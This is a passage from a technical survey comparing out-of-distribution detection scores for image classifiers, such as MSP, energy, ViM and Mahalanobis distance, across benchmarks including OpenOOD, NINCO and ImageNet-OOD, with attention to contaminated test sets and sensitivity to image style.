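Putting MSP and Mahalanobis distance on a common scale and adding them helped some networks detect textures, but it had no clear advantage on plants and animals.

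The objection to logit-based scores applies mainly to new-class detection, because failure detection needs to measure uncertainty about the label when the image belongs to a training class. One of Li and colleagues' own examples illustrates the difference. They took a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on two other datasets as OOD data. FPR95 was above 95% on SNLI and above 92% on QNLI.

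SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data. When the model labels an SNLI sentence pair correctly, a failure detector should accept it, so a high FPR95 on SNLI may not be a fault. QNLI is a different task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so accepting its inputs is much harder to defend.

Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a system should cope with changed inputs or flag them. The most direct way they discuss to flag new classes is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. They tried this with a network that learned keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised that bottles and cans were neither keyboards nor porcupines, but it could not do this for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

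## Choosing test sets of new classes

The best score for detecting new classes depends on which new classes the model encounters, but researchers have to choose a benchmark's classes in advance. They usually take images from existing datasets, and their choice can determine which score performs best.

### How OpenOOD builds a test

The first version of OpenOOD, released in 2022, relied mostly on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues expanded the ImageNet-1K tests in version 1.5 and added ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset that needs less computation. This version covers 40 methods, 20 of them post-hoc.

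CIFAR-100 has the same far-OOD sets as CIFAR-10 (digits, house numbers, textures and scenes), and its near-OOD sets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K have the same OOD sets as each other. Their near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and their far-OOD sets are iNaturalist plants, Textures, and a varied collection called OpenImage-O. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, which contains ImageNet-1K. NINCO has only 5,879 images, but the benchmark gives each dataset equal weight when it averages AUROC, so one NINCO image counts about eight times as much as one SSB-hard image.

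Datasets borrowed as test sets of new classes often contain some of the training classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scene dataset Places365 because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

The results for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 are averages over three training runs of a ResNet-18. The ImageNet-1K results come from a single publicly available ResNet-50, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

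Open-set recognition, a neighbouring field with much the same goal, often splits one dataset into known and new classes. For example, researchers might train a model on six CIFAR-10 classes and use the other four as new classes in testing. The known and new images then come from the same source, but ten classes are too few to represent most real uses.

### Eight groups and four leaders

The table shows AUROC in percent for seven scores from the 2023 tests, with the highest in each row in bold.

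| Training set and OOD group | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | GradNorm | ViM | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 54.9 | **88.7** | 87.1 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 57.6 | **93.5** | 90.4 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3 | **81.1** | 80.9 | 70.1 | 75.0 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 69.1 | **81.7** | 80.4 | 80.6 |
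| ImageNet-200, near | **83.3** | 82.9 | 82.5 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 84.3 | 91.3 | 92.3 | **93.9** |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 76.0 | 76.5 | 75.9 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 77.4 | **78.2** |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 85.2 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 90.3 | 92.7 | 93.7 | **95.7** |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, the best methods are ViM, the maximum logit, ViM again, MSP and ASH. When all 20 post-hoc methods are compared, six different methods come first, including nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 near-OOD (90.6%), relative Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 far-OOD (82.9%) and MSP with rescaled logits on ImageNet-200 near-OOD (83.7%).

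Some of these leads are too small to matter. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, the maximum logit beats energy by 0.14 points, and each score's standard deviation over the three training runs is about half that. Other differences are far too large to be due to chance. GradNorm is 33 points behind MSP on CIFAR-10 far-OOD and five points ahead of it on ImageNet-1K far-OOD. The ImageNet-1K comparison resembles the tests Huang and colleagues used when they introduced GradNorm.

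MSP trails the best of the seven scores by more on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. The gap is at most 2.2 points in the four near-OOD rows, but 2.8, 3.9, 3.8 and 10.5 points in the far-OOD rows. Zhang and colleagues note that most earlier work tested on far-OOD sets. Testing mostly on those sets would have made the newer scores' advantage over MSP look more general than it was.

Far-OOD images can be harder to detect than near-OOD ones. On CIFAR-100, five of the seven scores, including MSP, have a lower AUROC on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD sets are harder because Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by difficulty.

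Choosing test images because one score misjudges them can also bias a comparison of scores. According to *In or Out?*, ImageNet-O consists of images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence. This selection puts MSP at a disadvantage on that network, and probably on similar ones, because it keeps only images on which MSP fails.

ReAct has the highest average across the eight rows, 85.5%, though it leads none of them. ASH leads three rows but averages 82.8%, below MSP's 83.9%, because it does so badly on CIFAR-10.

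Newer scores have not ended this pattern, as SCALE's opposite results on ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-10 networks showed.

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) had already found such inconsistency with far fewer scores. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or house numbers and tested it on up to six other datasets. They excluded dataset pairs with many shared classes, such as CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have nine in common, and were left with 16 pairs. On these they compared MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and a simpler distance score of their own, without tuning any of them on OOD images.

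No score beat another on all 16 pairs, but the results were less even than the paper's title suggests. ODIN and Mahalanobis distance each beat MSP on 14 pairs, and Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12. MSP beat Mahalanobis distance on only two pairs, both with CIFAR-100 as the training set and OOD images of similar objects. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, for example, MSP had an AUROC of 78.1% and Mahalanobis distance 75.3%. On the same network, with house numbers as the OOD set, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 88.1% and MSP 80.7%.

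The choice of pairs also affects these totals. Six of the 16 pairs use resized versions of Tiny ImageNet or LSUN, a dataset of scenes. Zhang and colleagues later excluded these versions from their benchmark because resizing had introduced obvious artefacts. Mahalanobis distance beat both MSP and ODIN on all six pairs. Without them, it beat ODIN on six of 10 pairs, rather than 12 of 16.

The amount of training data also mattered. When Tajwar and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the images, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on three pairs instead of 12, and MSP on seven instead of 14. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix. Their own score, which averages the distances to 20 training images per class and needs no covariance matrix, beat Mahalanobis distance on ten of the 16 pairs with the reduced data.

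They also built two artificial datasets to show that the inconsistency doesn't come from faulty implementations. Each dataset consists of points in a plane, divided into two training classes and one new class.

In one dataset, the training classes form tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the new class lies around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier's boundary falls roughly halfway between the training classes, near (−6, −6). The new points are on the same side of it as the class around (−2, −2) but about three times as far away, so the classifier gives them higher confidence than points from either training class. MSP therefore has an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the closest training point has an AUROC of 100%.

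In the other dataset, the new points lie around the origin, between two spread-out training classes. They are close to the boundary, so MSP is low on them and its AUROC is 100%. But a few stray points from one training class lie near (−0.8, −0.8), close to the new points, so distance to the closest training point has an AUROC of only 32.5%.

That second failure comes from using the single closest point, and it does not affect every distance score. When Tajwar and colleagues instead averaged the distances to each class's points and took the smaller average, AUROC rose to 100%.

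### Training classes among the OOD images

The comparisons so far assume that every image labelled OOD belongs to a new class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked this for ImageNet-1K by inspecting 400 random images from each of 12 OOD test sets. They counted an image as contaminated if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 training classes, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

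The share of contaminated images was 59.5% in Places and 57.0% in Species, a collection of plant, animal and fungus photographs. It was 41.6% in SSB-hard and 53.4% in SSB-easy, which is meant to be the easier of the two. Only iNaturalist plants (2.5%) and OpenImage-O (4.9%) were close to clean. With 400 images, the larger percentages are accurate to within about five points.

Sometimes a whole test class overlaps with the training classes. For example, Places includes hayfields and cornfields, and ImageNet-1K has classes for hay and corn. Sometimes the class is new but a photograph in it contains an object from a training class, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

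Filtering by class names misses many images that belong to training classes. For example, ImageNet-21K's "police dog" class is not listed under any ImageNet-1K dog class, but most of its images show German shepherds, which are a training class. All five test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K had contamination rates between 20% and 53%.

Whether a test image of a new class can have a familiar object in the background depends on the system's purpose. One photograph in the audit shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges behind it. "Orange" is a correct answer if the task is to name any known object in the picture, but if the task is to name the main animal, it is an error and rejecting the photograph is correct. Labelling hayfields as new is harder to justify, because hay is a training class.

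### How contamination limits a perfect detector

Suppose a test has five ID images and ten images labelled OOD, but four of those ten show a training class. Of the 50 ID–OOD pairs, 30 contain an image of a new class, and a perfect detector ranks the ID image higher in all of them. In the other 20 pairs, both images show training classes, so the detector ranks the one labelled ID higher in only ten on average. Its expected AUROC is therefore 40 out of 50, or 80%.

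As with misclassified ID images, AUROC splits into two parts. If a share p of the OOD images is contaminated, then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-p)\times\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} + p\times\text{AUROC}_{\text{contaminated}}$$

If a fraction p of the OOD test images is contaminated, a perfect detector that scores those images like ID images has an AUROC of 1 − p/2, because its AUROC is 100% on the clean images and 50% on the contaminated ones. Its FPR95 is 0.95p, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts about 95% of the contaminated ones.

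Applying these formulas to the audit's contamination rates gives the following limits.

| Test set | Contaminated images | AUROC of a perfect detector | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3% | 56.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2% | 39.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% | 2.4% |

A real detector can exceed these AUROC limits by failing to recognise familiar objects. Suppose detector A is perfect and detector B is weaker, with an AUROC of 90% on the clean images. B also fails to recognise many familiar objects in the contaminated images, so it gives those images low scores and has an AUROC of 75% on them. With 40% contamination, A's overall AUROC is 80% and B's is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 75, or 84%. B scores four points higher on the benchmark, although A is ten points better at detecting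 new classes.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found this in individual photographs. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges behind the animal and accepted the image, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the same photograph "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected it, which the benchmark counted as a success.

The OpenOOD results also suggest that scores get better results when they miss familiar objects. The limits for the three ImageNet-1K far-OOD sets average 94.5%, or 95.4% when four overlapping classes are removed from Textures. ASH reached 95.7%, above both averages. Since ASH is unlikely to be perfect on the truly new classes, it probably gave many contaminated images lower scores than ordinary ID photographs. Some of those low scores may be reasonable, because a close-up of zebra stripes is an unusual picture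 of a zebra, but the benchmark counts them as detections of new classes.

### Rankings before and after cleaning

Bitterwolf and colleagues computed FPR95 on the same samples before and after removing the contaminated images. They used a vision transformer with two scores, MSP and Mahalanobis distance, on four test sets. FPR95 fell for both scores on every set, but it fell further for Mahalanobis distance. On Species it fell by 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance and 25.6 for MSP, and on Places by 26.3 and 19.6. Contamination had therefore hidden about seven points of difference between the two scores on each of these sets. Because the study compared only two scores, it doesn't show how cleaning would change a longer ranking.

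They also built a clean test set, NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". They chose 64 new classes using dictionary definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia, then looked at every image themselves. Because nobody can easily remember a thousand classes, they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions beside each image as a reminder. They removed any image that showed, or might have shown, even part of an object from a training class. They also removed images that didn't show the new class itself, such as photographs of animal tracks.

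The criteria for NINCO's classes were also strict. ImageNet-1K has an orangutan class whose listed names include the scientific name of only the Bornean species. A photograph of a Sumatran orangutan still doesn't qualify for NINCO, because the everyday word "orangutan" covers both species.

With a pretrained vision transformer, ViM had the lowest average FPR95 on the older, contaminated sets, but Mahalanobis distance had the lowest on NINCO. Relative Mahalanobis distance moved from sixth to second. These changes cannot all be due to cleaning, because NINCO also contains different classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues also evaluated many scores on cleaned samples from 11 of the older datasets. They report that results varied between datasets, but that the overall conclusions resembled those from NINCO.

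Even on clean images, no score was best for every classifier. Across a wide range of classifiers tested on NINCO, only relative Mahalanobis distance and scores based on the angle between feature vectors had a fairly consistently lower average FPR95 than MSP.

NINCO's average depends on its choice of classes as well. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose them for variety and difficulty rather than at random, since there is no list of every possible new class to sample from. More than half come from iNaturalist, a site where people share photographs of wildlife, so the average reflects performance on unfamiliar species more than on unfamiliar objects. ImageNet-OOD, another manually curated set for ImageNet-1K, is larger. Liang, Hou and colleagues report that it has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

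### Results for single classes

NINCO keeps its classes separate, so we can see how much the choice of one class matters. The table gives FPR95 in percent for five classes on the pretrained vision transformer, with the lowest value in each row in bold.

| New class | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | **22.1** | 23.5 | 25.0 | 27.9 | 38.2 |
| Door | 54.0 | **26.0** | **26.0** | 60.0 | 29.0 |
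| High heels | 46.5 | 35.4 | **32.3** | 79.8 | 40.4 |
| Fries | 38.0 | 30.0 | 39.0 | **3.0** | 22.0 |
| Donuts | 81.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 | **74.0** |

Each of the five scores is best, or tied for best, on at least one class. The classes have only about 90 images on average, so small differences mean little. MSP's lead over the maximum logit on sky, for example, comes from roughly one image. But Mahalanobis distance has by far the lowest FPR95 on fries and by far the highest on high heels. Its average FPR95 over all 64 classes was 27.5%, compared with 51.9% for MSP, so the average would badly mislead a user who expected photographs of shoes.

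All the scores failed on some of the same classes. The network often mistook the Galápagos fur seal for a sea lion, and on this class Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 98% and MSP accepted every image. The photographs do contain enough information to tell the two animals apart, because a classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, identified 92% of them as fur seals. However, that classifier had learned from labelled examples of the class, which a detector for new classes does not have.

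### Blank and artificial images

A score that detects unfamiliar animals may still miss a blank image. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple artificial image, including plain black, white and grey ones, which a camera might produce if it failed or something covered the lens. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images.

ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. On a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM did better than MSP on NINCO, with an average FPR95 of 41.5% against 47.2%. But on the same model, ViM accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected them all. On the pretrained vision transformer, ViM rejected every black image but accepted every white one.

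Including these images in an average would hide the problem. If black images were a sixty-fifth class in NINCO and ViM accepted all of them, its average FPR95 on the ConvNeXt would rise by less than one point, to 42.4%, still well below MSP's. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately from the average over photographs.

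## Separating new classes from changes in image style

Researchers usually take images of new classes from a different dataset than the training images, so the two sets differ in style as well as class. One set may contain more close-ups, drawings or printed text, or come from different cameras. A score can then appear to detect new classes when it is separating the sets by style.

### A perfect result without looking at the class

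Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise dogs from photographs, and a score gives 1 to every photograph and 0 to every drawing, whatever they show. The score's AUROC depends entirely on which images a benchmark labels as in-distribution and which it labels as out-of-distribution.

| Images to accept | Images to reject | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of dogs | Drawings of apples | 100% |
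| Photographs of dogs | Photographs of apples | 50% |
| Drawings of dogs | Photographs of apples | 0% |
| Drawings of dogs | Drawings of apples | 50% |

A benchmark that borrows its new classes from another source resembles the first row, although the difference in style is usually smaller.

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a real case almost as extreme. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used six other datasets as OOD data. Their style score uses only the network's first layer, where each channel produces a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image. The score takes the mean and standard deviation of each grid and estimates how common such values are among the training digits. These values don't record where the strokes are, so they contain little information about which character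 an image shows.

The style score had an AUROC of 99.8% against notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, while MSP had 88.8%. The style score reached at least 99.9% on the other five sets, which show clothing, textures, objects and scenes. A detector could therefore do well on all six sets without being able to recognize digits. MNIST is an unusually easy case, because white digits on a plain black background look unlike almost all other images. The method also briefly fine-tunes the network, so the result may not be purely post-hoc.

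### Building ImageNet-OOD

One way to separate new classes from changes in image style is to take the new classes from the same source as the training classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) does this for ImageNet-1K by drawing new classes from ImageNet-21K, which was collected by the same procedure. Test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K often contain training classes, so most of the work was in excluding those.

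ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. Yang and colleagues removed the training classes, every broader category above them and every narrower one below them. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes ice cream, a training class. They also removed the classes below "organism", where WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet does not list it above cattle, so removing only broader and narrower categories would have left it in.

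Another rule excludes classes that are new only in a narrow sense. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles could also be described as separating animals from vehicles, which would make a cat an unusual example of a known category. To avoid such cases, Yang and colleagues widened each training class to the most general category that still excluded the other training classes, and dropped candidate classes that fell inside one of these categories.

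They made the remaining choices by eye. Comparing the 5,074 candidates left after the WordNet filters with all 1,000 training classes would have taken more than five million comparisons, so they considered only classes that share a direct parent with a training class, as "coffee maker" does with "microwave". This left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs to compare. They dropped classes that people could not reliably tell apart from a training class, such as violas, which look like violins. They also dropped "aqualung", because nearly all its pictures show a scuba diver, which is a training class. Finally, they inspected the 1,000 images whose ResNet-50 features were closest to those of ImageNet-1K validation images. After about 26 hours of manual selection and review, they had 31,807 images from 637 classes.

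These rules also affected what the dataset covers. It has no animal classes and consists largely of tools, clothing, musical instruments, machines and food. But more than half of NINCO's classes come from a wildlife site, so the two manually cleaned sets test OOD scores on very different kinds of new class.

### Gains that disappear on ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K, including ResNets, DenseNets and RegNets, using the settings from each score's original paper. The nine scores include Max-Cosine and ASH-B. Max-Cosine is the largest cosine between an image's features and any class's weights, so unlike the logit, it doesn't depend on the lengths of these vectors. ASH-B is a version of ASH that gives all surviving activations the same value.

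The table shows average AUROC in percent. In the first two columns, the score must accept every ImageNet-1K validation image and reject images of new classes. In the first column, the new classes are from OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source than ImageNet-1K. In the second, they are from ImageNet-OOD. The last column uses the same images as the second, but the score must also reject ImageNet-1K images that the network misclassifies.

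| Score | New classes: OpenImage-O | New classes: ImageNet-OOD | Failures: ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | **86.9** |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | **80.7** | 84.8 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | **90.1** | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 65.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 55.0 |

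On OpenImage-O, the gain over MSP is 3.3 points for the maximum logit, 4.3 for ViM and 5.5 for ASH-B. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit beats MSP by only 0.7 points, ViM ties with MSP and ASH-B trails it by 0.3. The largest gain over MSP there is 0.9 points, from Max-Cosine.

In a separate test on one ResNet-50, ODIN without its change to the input image scored 3.4 points higher than MSP on OpenImage-O and 1.2 points higher on ImageNet-OOD. GradNorm scored lower than MSP on both, by 3.6 and 5.4 points respectively.

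One would expect these smaller gains if the newer scores had been detecting style. Yang and colleagues also looked at the images on which ViM or ASH-B differed most from MSP. ViM tended to give low scores to images that resemble textures, and ASH-B to images containing text. ViM's tendency was more prominent in OpenImage-O.

But the two test sets differ in more than style, because ImageNet-OOD's classes are closely related to the training classes. In the OpenOOD tests on ImageNet-1K, ASH's lead over MSP was much smaller on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones, so some of the lost advantage may come from the similarity of the classes. Comparing the two sets cannot separate these explanations, so tests that change the style and keep the class give stronger evidence.

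### Renditions, corruptions and a zoomed ostrich

One such test uses three sets of images that show ImageNet-1K classes with a changed appearance. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 of the classes, such as paintings, cartoons, origami and toys. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as blur and noise to ordinary photographs, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. Yang and colleagues counted all three sets as ID and used ImageNet-OOD for the new classes. As in the third row of the dog and apple example, relying on style leads to the wrong answer.

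With ImageNet-R as the ID set, MSP had an AUROC of 48.0%, the maximum logit 40.4%, energy 38.9% and ViM 35.9%. All nine scores had AUROCs below 50% on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so they usually ranked a photograph of a new object as more familiar than a rendition or sketch of a known one. MSP misranked the fewest pairs, but still more than half of them.

A small share of changed images can cancel the maximum logit's lead of 0.7 points over MSP. As with misclassified ID images, the AUROC for a mixture of ordinary and changed images is the weighted average of their separate AUROCs. If 10% of the familiar images are renditions, MSP has an AUROC of 0.9 × 79.8 + 0.1 × 48.0, or 76.6%, and the maximum logit has 76.5%. The lead disappears when renditions make up about 8% of the familiar images, or when corrupted images from ImageNet-C make up about 18%.

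A low score for a rendition could be useful if the classifier had mislabelled it, so Yang and colleagues kept only images that the classifier labelled correctly. For each score, they set a threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD and measured the percentage of these images that it also rejects.

| Score | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| Maximum logit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
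| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ReAct | 27.1 | 73.5 | 68.0 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0 | 91.7 | 80.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.8 | 92.3 | 83.1 |

MSP, the maximum logit and energy are almost equal on ordinary photographs. But MSP keeps 581 of every 1,000 renditions that the network labels correctly, while energy keeps only 388. Neither a change of class nor a wrong label can explain this difference, so it is the clearest evidence in the paper that the newer scores react more strongly to style.

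For example, Yang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on a photograph of an ostrich. The network labelled it correctly with about 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct each ranked it as more in-distribution than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. When they zoomed in on the bird, the network still gave the right label with 98% confidence, but the share of ImageNet-OOD images ranked below the photograph fell to 95.3% with MSP, 83.7% with energy, 61.6% with ViM and 61.4% with ReAct.

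For energy, the softmax formula offers a likely explanation. The logits below are invented.

| Image | Logits | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ostrich | (12, 0, 0) | more than 0.999 | 12.00 |
| Zoomed ostrich | (5, 0, 0) | 0.987 | 5.01 |
| New class | (6, 4, 0) | 0.879 | 6.13 |

Zooming lowers the largest logit, that of the ostrich class, from 12 to 5. MSP barely changes because the other logits are still much lower, but the energy score falls by more than half, to below that of the new class.

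### Matching images by distance

The renditions in ImageNet-R might be further from ordinary photographs than the new objects in ImageNet-OOD are, which would make them easier to detect with any reasonable score. Yang and colleagues therefore measured how far each image was from its closest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a separate network trained on unlabelled photographs outside ImageNet. They divided each dataset into 100 subsets by this distance, then measured how well each score separated every subset from ImageNet-1K.

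At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected renditions (ImageNet-R) better than new classes (ImageNet-OOD). Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line of AUROC against distance for each dataset and compared the intercepts. For energy, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The two datasets' intervals did not overlap for ViM or ReAct either, but they did for MSP.

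An intercept is the fitted value at a distance of zero, so the gap between two intercepts applies at other distances only if the lines have similar slopes. The test also includes renditions that the classifier mislabels, so it supports the results for correctly labelled images but would be weaker evidence on its own.

### Networks with random weights

Yang and colleagues also computed seven scores on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has not learned any distribution, so they argued that a sound score should perform at chance, with an AUROC of 50%.

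On ImageNet-OOD, the scores performed at about chance, but they ranked heavily blurred images as less familiar than ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs and noisy images as more familiar. They also tended to rank ImageNet-R images as more familiar. The same problem appeared on other convolutional networks, except with ViM on DenseNet-121.

Blur and noise change the sizes of a network's activations even when its weights are random, and the scores depend on those activations. The result for ImageNet-OOD is a useful check on the dataset because it suggests that the images resemble those in ImageNet-1K in basic properties such as blur and noise.

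However, this bias cannot explain why trained networks reject renditions, because untrained networks tended to make ImageNet-R look more familiar than ordinary photographs, while trained networks made it look less familiar. The sensitivity must therefore come mostly from what a network learns in training.

### The maximum logit's small gain

Even the maximum logit's remaining 0.7-point advantage on ImageNet-OOD does not come from detecting new classes better. Yang and colleagues split the image pairs by whether the network labelled the ID image correctly. The table gives AUROC in percent.

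| Pairs compared | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ID above new class | 86.9 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| Misclassified ID above new class | 54.7 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| Correct ID above misclassified ID | 86.4 | 77.7 | 76.2 |

The maximum logit is slightly worse than MSP at separating correctly labelled images from new classes. For misclassified images, its AUROC is 7.1 points higher than MSP's, because it ranks those images higher while ranking the new-class images nearly the same. For a network that labels 76% of ID images correctly, the difference on correctly labelled images lowers the maximum logit's overall AUROC by about 0.5 points relative to MSP, and the difference on misclassified images raises it by about 1.7.

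Failure detection reverses the result because those misclassified images count as errors to reject. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP had an AUROC of 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for the maximum logit. MSP also beat all eight other scores at failure detection on OpenImage-O and when the familiar images came from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C or ImageNet-Sketch. With ImageNet-R, its AUROC was 76.1%, compared with 66.4% for energy.

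Because all 13 networks are convolutional, these results may not hold for transformers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both kinds of network on SSB-hard, whose new classes also come from ImageNet-21K. On a ResNet-50, energy had an AUROC of 72.1% and Mahalanobis distance 46.9%. On a vision transformer, energy had 58.8% and Mahalanobis distance 71.3%. SSB-hard contains many images of training classes, which makes the exact figures unreliable, but the reversal is large. The weak results of feature distances on ImageNet-OOD therefore don't show that those scores are weak in general.

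### Three rules for changed images

Whether sensitivity to style is a fault depends on what a system should do with an image that shows a training class in a different style. Benchmarks follow three rules for such images, which differ in how they treat two sketches of dogs.

| Rule | Sketch of a dog, labelled "dog" | Sketch of a dog, labelled "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum detection | Accept | Accept |
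| Covariate-shift detection | Reject | Reject |
| Failure detection | Accept | Reject |

Full-spectrum detection rejects only images of new classes and accepts any image of a training class, even one that looks different from the training images. Yang, Zhou and Liu justify this by arguing that machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training images. A classifier's ability to recognise a sketched dog is of little use if the detector rejects every sketch.

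Covariate-shift detection rejects all changed images because a classifier may be unreliable on anything unlike its training data. It gives an early warning that conditions have changed, for example when a camera lens gets dirty, even if the classifier's labels are still correct. But it also rejects images that the classifier could have classified correctly.

Failure detection, described earlier, goes by whether the classifier's label is correct.

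### Results when every changed image is familiar

Yang, Zhou and Liu built three full-spectrum benchmarks. The first uses MNIST for training and adds house numbers and scanned postal digits as changed ID images. The second uses CIFAR-10 for training and adds corrupted CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The third uses chest X-rays to identify COVID-19. Its training images come from one regional collection, its changed ID images come from two other sources, and its near-OOD images are bone X-rays and CT scans.

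MSP's AUROC for separating MNIST digits from notMNIST letters fell from 88.8% to 32.5% when the test also included digits in other styles as images to accept. The fall was this large partly because MNIST supplied only 10,000 of the 45,330 images to accept, or 22%. If every image counted equally and the network was the same in both tests, a digit in another style scored higher than a letter in only about 17% of pairs.

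A network trained only on handwritten digits probably misreads many house numbers. Full-spectrum detection still counts rejecting those images as an error, so some of the rejections that lowered MSP's result would have been correct under failure detection.

The next table gives average AUROC in percent on the near-OOD sets. SEM is Yang, Zhou and Liu's own score.

| Training images | MSP | ODIN | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
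|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36.1 | 33.8 | 31.6 | 69.8 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.5 | 61.2 | 65.9 | 72.5 | 75.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 21.7 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 80.0 | 97.2 |

MSP beats energy on the first two benchmarks, as it does on ImageNet-OOD with changed images, but loses by a wide margin on the X-rays. Mahalanobis distance beats both on all three, which conflicts with its poor results on ImageNet-R. It had an advantage here because Yang, Zhou and Liu tuned it and ODIN on images set aside from one of the near-OOD datasets in each benchmark. Differences between the networks and the kinds of change may explain the rest of the conflict. MSP is therefore relatively less sensitive to style on ImageNet convolutional networks, but not on every task.

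SEM tries to subtract style from the score. It estimates the density of an image's last-layer features, which depend on both class and style, and the density of the first-layer statistics, which depend mainly on style. If class and style were independent, the first density would be the product of a class part and a style part, so dividing would leave the class part:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(\text{last-layer features}) - \log p(\text{style statistics})$$

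Suppose a house number has log-densities of −60 for its features and −50 for its style, and a letter that looks like MNIST has −30 and −5. Ranking by the features alone would place the letter higher. SEM subtracts the style log-density from the feature log-density, so the house number scores −10 and the letter −25, which is the right order for full-spectrum detection.

The correction makes detection worse when style is a reliable clue. When only MNIST digits were to be accepted, MSP separated them from textures with an AUROC of 99.3%, compared with 77.3% for SEM. When the changed digits were also to be accepted, SEM reached 74.5% and MSP 64.3%. The images to reject were the same in both tests, so the ranking depended on which digits the benchmark counted as familiar. SEM also relies on fine-tuning. Without it, SEM's near-OOD AUROC on the digit benchmark fell from 88.5% to 83.0%.

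OpenOOD v1.5 later included larger full-spectrum tests. *ImageNet-OOD* reports that Zhang and colleagues found detection significantly worse in the full-spectrum setting than in the traditional one.

### Results when every changed image is unfamiliar

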